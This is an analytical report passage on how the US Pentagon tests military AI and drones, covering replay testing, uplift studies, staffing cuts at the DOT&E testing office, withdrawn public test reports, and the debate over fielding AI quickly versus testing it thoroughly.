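Replaying recorded images through the old and new versions of a system is cheaper than flying both, and it can detect smaller differences between them. Suppose testers replay 2,000 images of vehicles, and the new version finds 60 that the old one missed but misses 110 that the old one found. The new version is clearly worse at this task. If most of the 110 are in forests, the testers know to fly over forests next. They still need some flights, because the recordings don't show how a crew will respond to the new version's alerts.

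Under the Pentagon's manual, each program has to decide in advance what will trigger a new test, such as a new sensor or a changed threat. Testers also have to support timely detection of data drift and the ability to restore an earlier version. An enemy's new camouflage can make unchanged software perform worse, so retesting should not always wait for an update. It is sensible to set a deadline for retesting too, as with the shelf life of a malware detector.

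The Defense Science Board wants testing to continue into training and operations, since much of what people learn about a system comes after its formal tests. Soldiers will fly the drone in exercises anyway, and recording those flights would cost little. But exercises rarely cover a balanced sample of conditions. A unit that always trains on the same open ground could add hundreds of flights without learning how the drone performs in towns.

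### Experts, measures and military benchmarks

The National Academies found little of this system in place at the Air Force in 2023. The Air Force had not developed a service-wide group of AI experts or the frameworks needed to test AI, and most projects had made up their own procedures. It had no standard way to measure how well people and AI worked together. It had appointed a chief of AI testing, but that officer lacked the authority to make changes across the service. The study recommended giving that authority to a general or senior civilian who reports to the Air Force secretary.

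The Pentagon has since filled part of the gap in written guidance. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon technical information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. But publishing guidance does not add experts, and the findings are three years old, so they cannot show how many experts the Air Force has now.

CNAS also recommends that operators work alongside developers early, and that testers keep revising the measures of success as plans for using the system change. It says contracts should require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". It also suggests adapting safety rules written for crewed aircraft. Losing an uncrewed prototype costs money but need not endanger a pilot, so testers could accept more crashes and learn faster.

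CSIS focuses on language models that help officers make decisions. Evaluators can score a target recogniser by counting correct answers, but there may be no single correct answer to how a commander should respond to a blockade. CSIS proposes judging these models as an army would judge junior staff officers, by whether they understand a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. Its earlier benchmark used international crises to measure whether models tended towards escalation or cooperation.

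It also recommends uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. Suppose officers produce a workable plan 60 percent of the time by themselves and 66 percent of the time with a model that scores 90 percent alone. The uplift, which is the figure a buyer needs, is 6 points. Evaluators should assign officers to the two groups at random, because those who volunteer to use AI may also be better planners.

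CSIS would run these studies in degraded conditions and collect the benchmarks in a shared repository. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also proposes a repository, along with red teaming before deployment and benchmarking throughout a model's life. A shared repository lets outsiders check the tests, but developers could also train on them, so the Pentagon would need to keep some scenarios private. CSIS would lead the project it proposes, so it has an interest in the idea's success.

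### The testing office in 2025 and 2026

Congress created an independent office, known as DOT&E, in 1983 to oversee operational testing across the US military. It approves test plans for major programs, watches the tests and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress, but it does not run most tests itself.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilian and 15 military positions, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The office had 94 staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

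The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later listed the authorised civilian positions in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The totals are sums of the rows in that list.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
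| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained about a quarter of the positions it had lost, mostly in space and cyber. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a starting figure of 126, which is higher than the table's, but the number falls to 30 in both.

The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Its remaining officers told GAO that they each had more programs, or programs in areas they did not know well. They said this raised the risk of fielding weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. GAO found that the changes had also streamlined some processes. The officers' account of their workload fits the staffing figures, though they have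 an interest in a larger office.

In July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports disappeared from its public website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded their return in August (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Пентагон удалил рассекреченные данные о военных испытаниях за 25 лет* (Telyashev, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Bloomberg report. The risk is plausible, but removing old reports does little about copies that others already have, and the watchdog group POGO has put an archive of the reports online.

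The written rules for AI have changed less than the office has. The manual dates from December 2024, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the AI guidebook in February 2025. The Department of Defense (2026) has also issued a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems.

But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The Pentagon planned to add them once test methods had matured, and the AI guidebook also leaves generative AI for later. Meanwhile, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Someone may well have tested that combination thoroughly, but not under this manual's procedures.

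In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy meant to speed up military use. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law if that requirement slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board presumably could waive much of the testing manual, which is department policy, but not the operational testing that Congress requires for major programs.

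A separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI was also thinly staffed, with three of its ten authorised positions filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues for moving faster because he sees military AI as a race. In the strategy, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A weapon that arrives two years late can't protect anyone during the delay, and the enemy it was tested against may have changed. Front-line use also produces information that test ranges can't, because real opponents don't follow a test plan. Even critics of the cuts would find it hard to deny that the Pentagon is slow. Gene Dodaro, as head of GAO, called it "alarmingly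 slow" at delivering new weapons, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*.

Those who want more testing before fielding reply that soldiers and civilians get hurt when flaws are discovered in combat. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* stresses that operational tests show whether a weapon is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. The enemy also learns from early use. If it captures the first version of the scout drone, it can look for weaknesses that later versions may share.

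Whether to field a drone before testing is complete depends on how much harm its failures cause. Suppose the army flies 100 missions a month with an early version. It succeeds on 40 percent of them in the first month, and fixes raise this by 4 points a month, to 60 percent in the sixth. If the army instead tests for six months, it starts at 60 percent. Fielding early therefore yields 300 extra successes and 300 extra failures over those six months. The army should probably field the drone now if a failure means only that it falls into a field, but the extra successes may not be worth it if some failures mean that artillery fires at a bus.

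The calculation also assumes that fixes arrive every month. Helsing's engineers seem to have improved the HF-1 this way after poor early results, but this requires crews to record failures and the company to act on them. Otherwise, early fielding still produces failures, but developers learn little from them.

Better testing can also make delivery faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies, which bring complex products to market quickly by testing in short, repeated cycles. It made 13 recommendations, and Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not addressed any of them. Involving testers early would help both sides of the dispute, because faults are cheaper to fix before production.

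The disagreement is sharpest over the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. As of February 2026, the testing office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some tests, though they described a possibility, not a proven practice. A cheap scout drone may not need a Pentagon official watching every trial, but the case for outside oversight is much stronger when the software chooses what to attack.

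### Forecasts and combat records

Public data are not sufficient to determine how much protection operational tests provide. The best evidence would pair a forecast made before fielding with combat results for the same version of the system. Both records would need to describe the jamming and weather and use the same method for counting failed launches. The published trial and combat figures for the HX-2 do not meet these requirements.

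Restoring the Pentagon's annual reports would provide only test results, and this comparison also needs results from combat. Armies have good reason to keep combat results secret, because an enemy could use a table of hit rates by jamming level to work out how much jamming to buy. But armies could give both sets of figures to auditors with security clearance, who could publish the average forecast error without naming the weapons.
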